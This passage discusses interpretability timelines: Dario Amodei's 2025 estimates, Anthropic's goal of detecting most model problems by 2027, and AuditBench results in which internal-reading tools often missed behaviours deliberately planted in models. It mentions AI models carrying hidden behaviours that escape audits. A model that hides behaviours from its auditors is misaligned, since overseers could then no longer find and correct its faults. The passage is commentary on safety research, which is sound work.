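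In 2025, Dario Amodei estimated that interpretability would take five to ten years to mature, which meant 2030 to 2035, but he thought that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He called this a race, and wanted export controls on chips to buy time. Anthropic had also set itself the nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

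With weeks to go before 2027, the public evidence is not encouraging. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals often failed to find even planted behaviours, and finding unknown problems in a commercial model would be much harder. Anthropic may have better methods that it hasn't published.
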